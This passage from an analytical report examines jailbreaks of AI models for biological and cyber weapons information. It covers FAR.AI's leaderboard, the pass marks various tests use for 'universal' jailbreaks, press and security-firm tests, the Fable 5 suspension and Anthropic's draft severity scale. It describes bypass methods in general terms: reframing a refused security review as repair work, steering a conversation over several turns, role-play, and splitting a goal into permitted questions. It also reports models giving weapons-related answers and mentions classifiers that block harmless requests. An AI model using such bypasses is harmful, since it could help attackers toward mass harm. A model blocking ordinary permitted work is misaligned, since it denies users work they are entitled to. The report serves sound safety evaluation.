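A fall from ten to zero among the same 500 combinations is too large to be chance. The counts don't show how large the improvement was, because a method would drop out of the total whether it fell from 80% to 70% or to 10%. But the pattern fits a developer that has put most of its effort into biology. When the team sent the requests without any jailbreak, Grok 4.5's API blocked more than 80% of the biological ones before the model began to answer, and none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. Gemini's API blocked nearly all the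 biological requests and almost nothing else.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary for general readers, blurs this difference by stating that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical results don't support this for biology, because $58 is the average cost of finding a method that is universal in at least one domain, and none of the methods was universal in biology.

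The summary also gives $24 as the cost in Grok's weakest domain, cyber. Under the full formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The two estimates identify the same models as weakest but different domains, perhaps because the full formula accounts for near-duplicates and for methods that barely meet the threshold.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. In it, FAR.AI asks developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that none of the common techniques it lists, alone or in easily found combinations, can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the standard.

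Timm and colleagues recommend the layers of training, filters and monitoring that other companies already use, and advise developers to test combinations of attacks as well as individual attacks. They intend the standard as a minimum and say that a model can meet it without being secure.

Developers can also train against a fixed list of attacks. A company could block these 67 techniques and rise on the leaderboard without becoming much better at stopping new ones. FAR.AI held back some attacks and redacted details of the successful ones, which should limit this problem, and it plans to update the list.

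The test covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect score. Fable 5's API blocked all 360 requests, across every domain, when they were sent without a jailbreak. That is the right response to these requests, but Anthropic acknowledges that many users complain Fable's safeguards are too broad, and the leaderboard doesn't measure how often they block harmless requests.

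### Why finding none doesn't show security

The test's most important omission is adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and use its responses to improve the next attempt. FAR.AI left them out because running them for each combination and request would have been too expensive. The test's follow-up messages are fixed in advance, regardless of how the model responds. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the models that scored zero.

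FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, yet AISI's experts had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours. FAR.AI also found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had found some in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI changed its safeguards after AISI's tests, which may explain part of the difference. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 91.5% for Astra. Jailbreaks that get past Sol's own training are therefore not rare. OpenAI gives these figures as evidence of better refusal training, so the outer filters may have caught many of the requests Sol didn't refuse.

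In biology, too, FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 doesn't show what an attacker would pay for another method. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the seven hours that AISI's expert needed in 2025 would cost $1,400, roughly a tenth as much. However, the expert was attacking an older system, and a would-be bioweapon maker may not know anyone with those skills.

The random sample also doesn't rule out a large number of untried jailbreaks. A success rate of 3 in 1,000 would be consistent with finding none, and at that rate, 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations would work. The expert's 500 failures make so high a rate less likely for the two strongest models, but they can't rule out a small group of unusual combinations that the expert didn't think to include.

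A count of universal jailbreaks also doesn't include dangerous questions that a model answers without one. An attacker could ask those first and look for a jailbreak only for the rest. No model answered more than one of FAR.AI's 72 biological requests without a jailbreak, even with ten tries at each. SecureBio found a much lower refusal rate, 66%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is probably in large part because FAR.AI chose technical requests with little legitimate use and counted only detailed answers.

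FAR.AI also did not check whether the jailbroken answers were correct or would help anyone carry out an attack. This omission matters most for Grok and Gemini, where it isn't clear how many of the hundreds of successful methods would be useful to a novice. Timm and colleagues overstate the findings of Zhu and colleagues when they cite them as evidence that the loss of accuracy under a jailbreak disappears as models improve. Even the strongest model in that study lost some accuracy.

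### Eight answers out of ten

"Universal" means different things in these tests and in the companies' contests. A method that gets a model to answer eight out of ten biological questions, in enough detail to satisfy every grader, could count as universal in one and not the other.

| Test | Pass mark | Result for this method |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 summary | The majority of questions in a domain | Passes |
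| FAR.AI's leaderboard | More than 75% of requests in a domain | Passes |
| Anthropic's later bounty rounds, "high-risk vulnerability" | More than five of eight questions | Probably passes |
| AISI's Trends Report | A "high rate" of compliance, with no figure given | Unclear |
| Anthropic's 2024 contest | All ten questions | Fails |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty | All ten questions with one prompt | Fails |

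The same method could therefore count as a universal jailbreak on FAR.AI's leaderboard but not qualify for OpenAI's top reward. If FAR.AI reports 20 universal jailbreaks of one model and a company reports none of another, the difference may come entirely from the pass marks they used.

The number of questions also affects how precisely a test estimates the success rate. If the questions are a random sample, eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 49–94%. About the same rate on FAR.AI's list, 58 out of 72, narrows the range to 70–88%. FAR.AI's estimate is therefore more precise, although its mark is lower than the bounty's.

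A bounty that requires all ten answers will seldom reward a method that barely meets FAR.AI's threshold, but it will also reject most methods that work 80% of the time. That makes sense for a company that wants to pay only for the worst failures. A regulator who wanted to know whether a model had serious weaknesses would learn more from FAR.AI's threshold.

Neither rule depends on which questions the method fails to answer. FAR.AI's technical biology requests cover six areas, including viruses, bacteria and toxins, with six requests in each. A method could fail on every virus request, answer all the others and still count as universal, though it would be useless to someone who wanted to work with a virus. A method that answered only the six virus requests, about 17% of the technical requests, would count as narrow even if it covered everything that person needed to ask.

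## Press and security-firm tests with narrower jailbreaks

Journalists, scientists and security companies have published several cases in which a model gave weapons-related biological information after a simple trick, a short conversation or a plain request. None of them demonstrated a universal biological jailbreak. They still matter for the severity class because, if such answers already make a weapon attainable, developers who grade jailbreaks mainly by breadth are missing part of the danger. The strength of each case as evidence depends on whether one method worked on many questions, whether qualified people checked the answers, and whether the answers went beyond what a search engine would find.

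### NBC's single prompt

*ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports that NBC News tried a short jailbreak prompt on four OpenAI models and on GPT-5, then the company's flagship. Reporters used it on questions about explosives, poisons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and collected hundreds of harmful answers. NBC did not publish the prompt's wording because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several of the models.

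| Model | Share of attempts that worked |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 97.2% (243 of 250) |
| o4-mini | 93% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 0% (0 of 20) |

The latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok also refused NBC's questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. GPT-5's twenty refusals in a row are compatible with a true jailbreak success rate of up to 14%, so it may have been less secure than it looked. ChatGPT also switched free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, and the prompt worked on that model about half the time.

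Of these cases, NBC's comes closest to a universal jailbreak. The top two rates would pass FAR.AI's 75% mark if they held within biology, but NBC combined results across topics, including bank fraud. The result for the open-weight models adds little, since their guardrails can be removed anyway.

Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons. Many individual steps appeared correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work as a complete set of instructions. She also pointed out that a Google search would find the same information. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about OpenAI's current defences.

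### Cisco's five turns and the 88% figure

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that researchers at the networking company Cisco had bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. According to Digital Trends, they gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions until they got potentially dangerous answers. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI security team, told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. Digital Trends does not report how many questions the researchers asked, what counted as a success or whether experts reviewed the answers, so the demonstration shows that the safeguards could fail quickly, but not how often they fail or how useful the answers were.

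The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* adds that attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time. That figure matches one in a Cisco report from May, and it isn't a success rate for biology. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt to each reply. The table gives attack success rates for six of the models.

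| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The conversations covered many subjects, including murder, human exploitation and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. Most subjects received only five attacks per model, so a model's rate for one of those subjects could change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang warn readers not to treat such figures as precise. They also chose some prompts because those prompts tend to succeed, and they tested the models without a finished product's content filters, which provide much of the protection in biology.

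Cisco gave each attack a yes-or-no label for whether it had met the attacker's objective. Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels or report how many had been reviewed by people, and they caution that the result is not a "ground-truth harm rate". An answer could therefore count as a success without being correct or useful.

The rates may understate the problem in one respect, because they count individual attacks and each conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. If every attack on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 11.16% chance of success, about 43% of conversations would contain at least one successful attack. Attacks in the same conversation probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate.

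Cisco grouped its attacks into five broad strategies, such as role-play. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of strategy. Average success rates varied only from about 20% to 30% between strategies, but within each strategy the strongest and weakest models differed by about 80 percentage points or more. Because the attacker adapted during each conversation, the results don't show that a fixed method would carry over from one question to the next. Even a method that takes five messages per question would be easy to reuse if it did carry over, since 40 answers would take only 200 messages.

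### Transcripts from scientists

Some scientists got worrying answers without an obvious jailbreak. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, draws on more than a dozen conversations between experts and chatbots. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, often asked questions as a scientist exploring virology, and sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. He found errors in them but thought they could still significantly help someone with malicious intent.

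The Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity, a more thorough check than NBC's or Cisco's. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, who has worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus.

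The transcripts are a selection, and The Star does not report how many conversations produced nothing alarming. Esvelt also knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, which a beginner could not. David Relman's experience is harder to attribute to his expertise. An AI company had hired the Stanford microbiologist to test an unreleased model, and he said it answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". A model that suggests the next step unprompted helps a novice who doesn't know what to ask. The company added some safeguards afterwards, but Relman considered them insufficient.

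Whether the answers went beyond public sources is disputed. Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's Gemini chats and found the information public and harmless. The Times withheld many details for safety, so readers can't check either side's judgement.

The Times also tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, which then discussed details of a lethal virus. This test showed that a known method worked on one subject, but not whether it would have worked on others.

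### The users who asked ChatGPT

The Journal's investigation, which CybersecAsia dates to 25 July 2026, also covered real users. After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in summer 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked it about biological weapons and poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Journal most of the questions concerned poisons. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". Pearl doesn't report how many answers they reviewed or how many they judged that way.

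Some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said a high school biology student could follow. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Easy instructions can still fail, so the employees' judgement doesn't show whether the guides would have worked.

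OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the authorities. It says it reports conversations when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account of the investigation, describes a user who asked how to make the toxin ricin, received a detailed explanation and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill his parents. It also notes that the Journal could not tell whether users were seeking weapons or testing the chatbot's limits. OpenAI says its safeguards have since become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*.

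These cases don't test a jailbreak, since different people asked different questions and no shared method appears in the coverage. They do show that some people received dangerous answers without a demonstrated universal jailbreak. Most of the questions were about poisons, so the cases also fall partly outside the argument for a separate class. A poison does not spread from person to person, and making one may take far fewer steps than making a virus. One accurate answer might therefore be enough for a murder, but it would get someone only a small part of the way to a pandemic. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, places toxins such as ricin between improvised chemicals and complex biological agents.

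A case in India shows how little advice a would-be poisoner might seek. In August 2025, police in Gujarat arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract ricin for an Islamic State attack. An investigator told the Times that the man had consulted ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had sought information already available online.

### Unverified claims of broader jailbreaks

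Two security companies have claimed methods that work across many subjects. *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), a press release from the Seoul firm AIM Intelligence, describes a "near-universal jailbreak vector" that produced instructions for chemical and biological weapons. It gives no list of questions or success rate, and mentions no expert review. The claim is plausible, given the automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that Zhu and colleagues later reported. But Anthropic's bounty hunters usually needed dozens of hours, so a claim of 30 minutes needs better evidence than a press release.

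The other claim concerns two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The BBC report *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026) quotes Peter Garraghan of the testing firm Mindgard as saying that "once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic". Moonshot took the findings seriously enough to begin an internal review and discuss them with Mindgard, but those steps don't confirm them. Garraghan's remark also doesn't address accuracy, and a model that will discuss any topic may give poor answers about many of them.

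### Are a few answers enough?

Critics of the emphasis on universal jailbreaks argue that an attacker may need only a few good answers. Kuhn's point about experienced attackers supports this, and Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough. GNET adds that a chatbot can help people with relevant background combine open-source information into a plan, check its feasibility and put the steps in order. On this view, an answer can provide uplift even if every fact in it is public, because the model has selected and arranged those facts.

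An attacker might also collect only answers that the safeguards allow. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026) relays an unverified claim that someone can combine such answers outside the model into knowledge the model would have refused to give. In a small example from Esvelt's transcripts, ChatGPT declined to model the airborne spread of biological material because the result would be too easy to misuse, then modelled the spread of pollen. An attacker can also take a refused question elsewhere, as FAR.AI points out in its launch announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

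However, a person has to understand a project well enough to know which questions to ask before they can divide it into harmless ones. That makes the method more useful to a trained biologist than to the novice in Anthropic's threat model. Another model with weaker safeguards could plan the questions for a novice, but the novice would still have to notice when two answers didn't fit together.

Developers reply that critics mistake convincing text for practical help. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told the Times there is "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. Batalis's review supports her, since the steps looked sound individually but probably would not have worked together. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubts that an amateur could assemble a virus, which he compares to taking apart a Swiss watch and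 putting it back together. He worries more about experienced people who use AI. Futurism's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* cites Rand's opposing argument, made in 2025, that models released the year before could guide laypeople through developing a biological weapon.

The developers' point about public information also weakens the case for focusing on universal jailbreaks. Suppose a project needs 40 answers and 36 are easy to find online, so the attacker needs only four from the model. Using the invented figures from earlier, four narrow jailbreaks would take 24 hours and a universal one about 50. The more of the project public sources cover, the less an attacker gains from a universal jailbreak. Developers can answer that public sources lack troubleshooting, but then they have to show that most of the 40 questions are about troubleshooting.

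### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Reviewers have mostly judged the chatbots' answers in isolation. A better test would give two groups the same amount of time to write a plan, one with only a search engine and the other with a search engine and the disputed answers. Specialists who didn't know which group had written each plan could then judge whether it would work. If the plans were equally good, the answers added little to public sources.

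To test the argument about permitted answers, red teamers would have to ask only questions that the safeguards allow. Graders could compare the combined result with an unguarded model's answer, as Anthropic does in its contests, and specialists could check whether the parts work together. The red teamers should include both beginners and trained biologists. If only the biologists succeeded, the method would reveal a serious gap in the defences against experts, but the argument about novices would still largely hold.

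The number of answers needed is harder to establish, because Anthropic's trials with an unguarded model don't show how much three or four would help. A new trial could add a group limited to a small, fixed number of unguarded answers. If that group did nearly as well as people with unlimited access, a narrow jailbreak would deserve almost the same severity rating as a universal one.

OpenAI's records of the accounts it banned are also relevant, because they would show how many questions each person asked, over how many days, and whether anyone returned for help after an experiment failed. Repeated requests for troubleshooting would support Anthropic's picture of a long project. Short exchanges would be harder to interpret, because someone who stopped after three answers may have lost interest, been banned or learned enough.

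## The Fable 5 suspension and the proposed severity scale

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two Claude models after researchers used a narrow jailbreak to get past the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers. The jailbreak concerned software flaws, not biology, but Anthropic defended itself with the same distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks that it uses for biological weapons. It then published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

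### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anthropic made Fable generally available with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos fewer safeguards and limited access to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

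Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify several vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the report, describes the procedure in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). The researchers used open-source code with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when they presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then turned its output by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

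On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told the news site Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that users lost access at about 10 p.m.

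In between, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

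On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

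### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, says he cited laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The Commerce Department declined to comment. The public explanation therefore comes mostly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and from officials who spoke anonymously.

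The officials mainly claimed that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic told them that the bypass was simple and that other available models could do the same work, but Fortune (2026) reports that the officials did not accept this. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, drawing on reporting by Politico, says the officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national security concerns.

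Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to cooperate and that the administration acted reluctantly. Sacks has often clashed with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. A senior official cited in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) said the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

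The order may also have had another motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects it to fears that China could gain access to Mythos, although Semafor could not establish which organisation had used the model or how. A better severity scale might have settled the argument about dangerous capabilities, but it would not have resolved the complaints about Anthropic's conduct or the concerns about China.

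Outside critics of the process included Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He said that regulation should follow clear rules and apply equally across the industry, and that on the available facts this decision did not. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* reports that the order followed a long dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of the company's models. Sacks denied that the two were connected.

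### How far "narrow" works as a defence

On the evening of the order, Anthropic objected that "a narrow potential jailbreak" should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some non-universal jailbreak, so treating any such jailbreak as grounds for recall would stop all new releases.

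That is a good argument against withdrawing a model over just any jailbreak, but a weaker one against withdrawing it over a narrow jailbreak that unlocks something severe, which the officials said had happened. A jailbreak that could only find an unknown flaw in power station software would be narrow and still very dangerous.

Anthropic's better argument was about uplift. The company tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, an attacker gained nothing from the bypass in these examples. Moussouris also considered the requests defensive, and she and Willison both think it is absurd to penalise a coding model for repairing security flaws.

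However, the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which the researchers had planted or taken from public lists. The bypass may be able to produce more than it had so far. If it also worked on difficult code, where Mythos can find flaws that other models miss, the other models' success on easy flaws would be irrelevant. A better test would use the bypass on code with flaws that only Mythos can find and measure how much of Mythos's ability remained. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

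It is also unclear how narrow the method was. It unlocked one type of task, but someone could try that task on any number of programs. CNAS, citing Fable's model card, reports that the UK institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Both are compatible with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

When Anthropic restored Fable, it sorted jailbreaks into three grades according to what they get past. Its classifiers block requests that are clearly dangerous, requests that could be used for either attack or defence, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the "safety margin". It blocks these requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

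| Grade | What the jailbreak unlocks | Hypothetical parallel in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, sometimes ambiguous ones | An ordinary virology question that a cautious filter blocks |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | One hazardous answer about one step |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Most hazardous questions in the field |

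Anthropic graded every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June as minor. It could therefore say that Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards but that no harm followed, because the classifiers had been blocking more than they needed to.

The boundary between minor and harmful depends partly on what other models can do. In its list of blocked uses, Anthropic counts finding a vulnerability as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find it. It lists writing exploits as high-risk in general, without that exception. The exploit in Amazon's report therefore seems to be something Anthropic meant to block, even though any of the eight models could have written it. Anthropic can still call the jailbreak minor because its description of that grade includes some ambiguous behaviour, but a stricter reader could call the jailbreak narrow and harmful.

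The grades also combine breadth with harm. Anthropic says narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. The scale therefore has no obvious grade for a jailbreak that yields a single disastrous answer.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic scores breadth and harm separately in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it published within days of Fable's return. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

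| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do the same job | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

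Capability gain means uplift, and breadth means universality. The other two axes describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Anthropic considers knowledge of hacking under capability gain and skill with language models under ease of weaponization. An attacker might need great skill to make a jailbreak work but get only beginner's material from it, or the reverse.

The quality of the output also affects capability gain. A technique scores lower if it produces ten supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which are real, because the attacker still needs expert judgement.

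The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

The provisional level is a floor. An assessor may raise it but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

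- a single output is severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer has no quick way to stop the jailbreak;
- the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other known weaknesses.

In its worked examples, Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and a harmless exercise from common hacking tutorials as CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

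On Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would also be CJS-0. Its breadth would be above zero because it was used to find several vulnerabilities, but breadth doesn't count if other models can do the same work without a bypass. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities would have scored it differently on the first axis. The scale gives the two sides common terms, but they would still have to agree on a test of capability gain. Anthropic also wrote the draft during and after a dispute in which it argued for the low score.

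### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a widely used logging component, to show how a jailbreak's grade changes with time. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model to find the flaw. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the gain is zero and the same behaviour is graded CJS-0.

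The example makes sense for software, where defenders can use the same ability as attackers to find a flaw and repair it first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that the security landscape keeps changing as people discover new vulnerabilities and patch old ones, and that an advanced capability today may become routine defensive practice later. When a capability becomes common in cybersecurity, attackers gain access to it but also lose some of their advantage.

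Much less of this is true in biology. If a method for making a pathogen more dangerous becomes public, anyone can look it up, but nobody can send the population a patch. A jailbreak that revealed the method would then provide no capability gain and score CJS-0. That score would correctly measure what the jailbreak adds, but not the level of danger, which would be higher than before the method became public.

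The choice of baseline matters even more when the new source is another AI model. Anthropic's original biological threshold used a fixed baseline, the tools of 2023, while the CJS scale includes other public models available at the time of the assessment. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no biological safeguards. A universal biological jailbreak of Claude could immediately fall from critical to informational on the CJS scale, though its grade would not change under the 2023 baseline.

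Both rules are defensible, but they have different uses. A moving baseline shows how much a repair would help now, which helps an engineer decide what to fix first. A fixed baseline is better for judging whether the industry as a whole has made an attack easier, and it prevents each company from excusing its own weak safeguards by pointing to everyone else's.

### Two hypothetical biological jailbreaks

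Anthropic wrote the CJS scale for cybersecurity and still describes it on its page as an early draft. As of early October 2026, no revised or biological version appears to have followed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the partners are also looking for a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". Biology needs that definition at least as much as cybersecurity does.

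We can still apply the four axes to biology. Suppose one jailbreak, already posted on a forum, gets a model to answer every blocked biological question, but only with facts from a standard textbook. Another works on a single question, but gets the model to give an expert-level solution to a step where people usually fail. One researcher has found this second jailbreak and reported it privately.

Anthropic gives 4 as the top score for capability gain. For illustration, the figures below use an assumed range of 0 to 4 for the other axes as well. The textbook jailbreak appears twice because two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether its answers add anything.

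| Axis | Textbook facts, no gain | Textbook facts, slight gain | One expert-level answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 4 | 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 4 | 3 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 4 | 0 |
| Total | CJS-0 | 13 | 7 |

If the textbook facts add nothing, the scale sensibly treats the jailbreak as harmless, even though it works on everything and embarrasses the developer. This is a useful correction to any contest that counts answers regardless of whether the attacker could have found them elsewhere.

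If the assessor decides that the facts save a beginner a little time, the textbook jailbreak's total rises from 0 to 13 out of 16, almost twice the expert-level answer's total. Halving the weight of the other three axes would not change the order, since the totals would be 7 and 5.5.

Specialists dispute whether selecting and ordering public facts counts as uplift. Depending on the answer, a broad jailbreak could be rated at the bottom of the CJS scale or near the top.

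The discretionary rules correct only one of these errors. An assessor could raise the expert-level answer's rating, because a single output may be severe enough by itself. But the provisional level is a floor, so the assessor couldn't lower the textbook jailbreak's rating even after concluding that its breadth had inflated the total. Multiplying capability gain by breadth would avoid the jump at zero, but the expert-level answer would then score zero because its breadth is zero. A biological scale might work better if it graded the two dangers separately and used the higher grade.

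### What fits biology and what doesn't

Discoverability applies well to biology, since Anthropic already ranks public jailbreaks first among the biological dangers. The penalty for unreliable output also applies, and it should probably be larger. A hacker can often run code and see within minutes whether it works, while someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before discovering the problem and may never learn its cause.

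Capability gain needs more adjustment. An assessor using the CJS scale gives a higher score to output that speeds up experts than to output that "only" helps novices, but Anthropic's CB-1 threshold in biology is about novices. A jailbreak that brought thousands of beginners up to the level of a competent technician might be more dangerous than one that saved a specialist a week. A biological scale would probably need separate scores for experts and novices.

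Ease of weaponization is the axis that fits biology worst. In cybersecurity, the model's output can be all or most of the weapon, so a jailbreak that works on the first try leaves the attacker little else to do. In biology, the output is advice, and the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Months may pass before anything happens. A biological jailbreak could therefore get the highest score for working on the first try even if nearly all the difficulty of carrying out an attack remained. The axis would have to measure the remaining laboratory work, which an expert in language models can't judge.

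#### Dependent steps

Anthropic recognises in its draft that harm may require several steps, and says a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them. It treats universal biological jailbreaks as a separate class for the same reason. But an axis based on the number of tasks a jailbreak unlocks can't show whether the tasks it doesn't unlock are the ones that matter.

In a hypothetical ten-step project, a novice has a 5% chance of completing each step alone and a 90% chance with the model's help. If a jailbreak unlocks help with nine steps, the novice's chance of finishing the project is about 2%. If it unlocks help with all ten, the chance is about 35%. The breadth score would hardly change, because the jailbreak unlocks only one more task.

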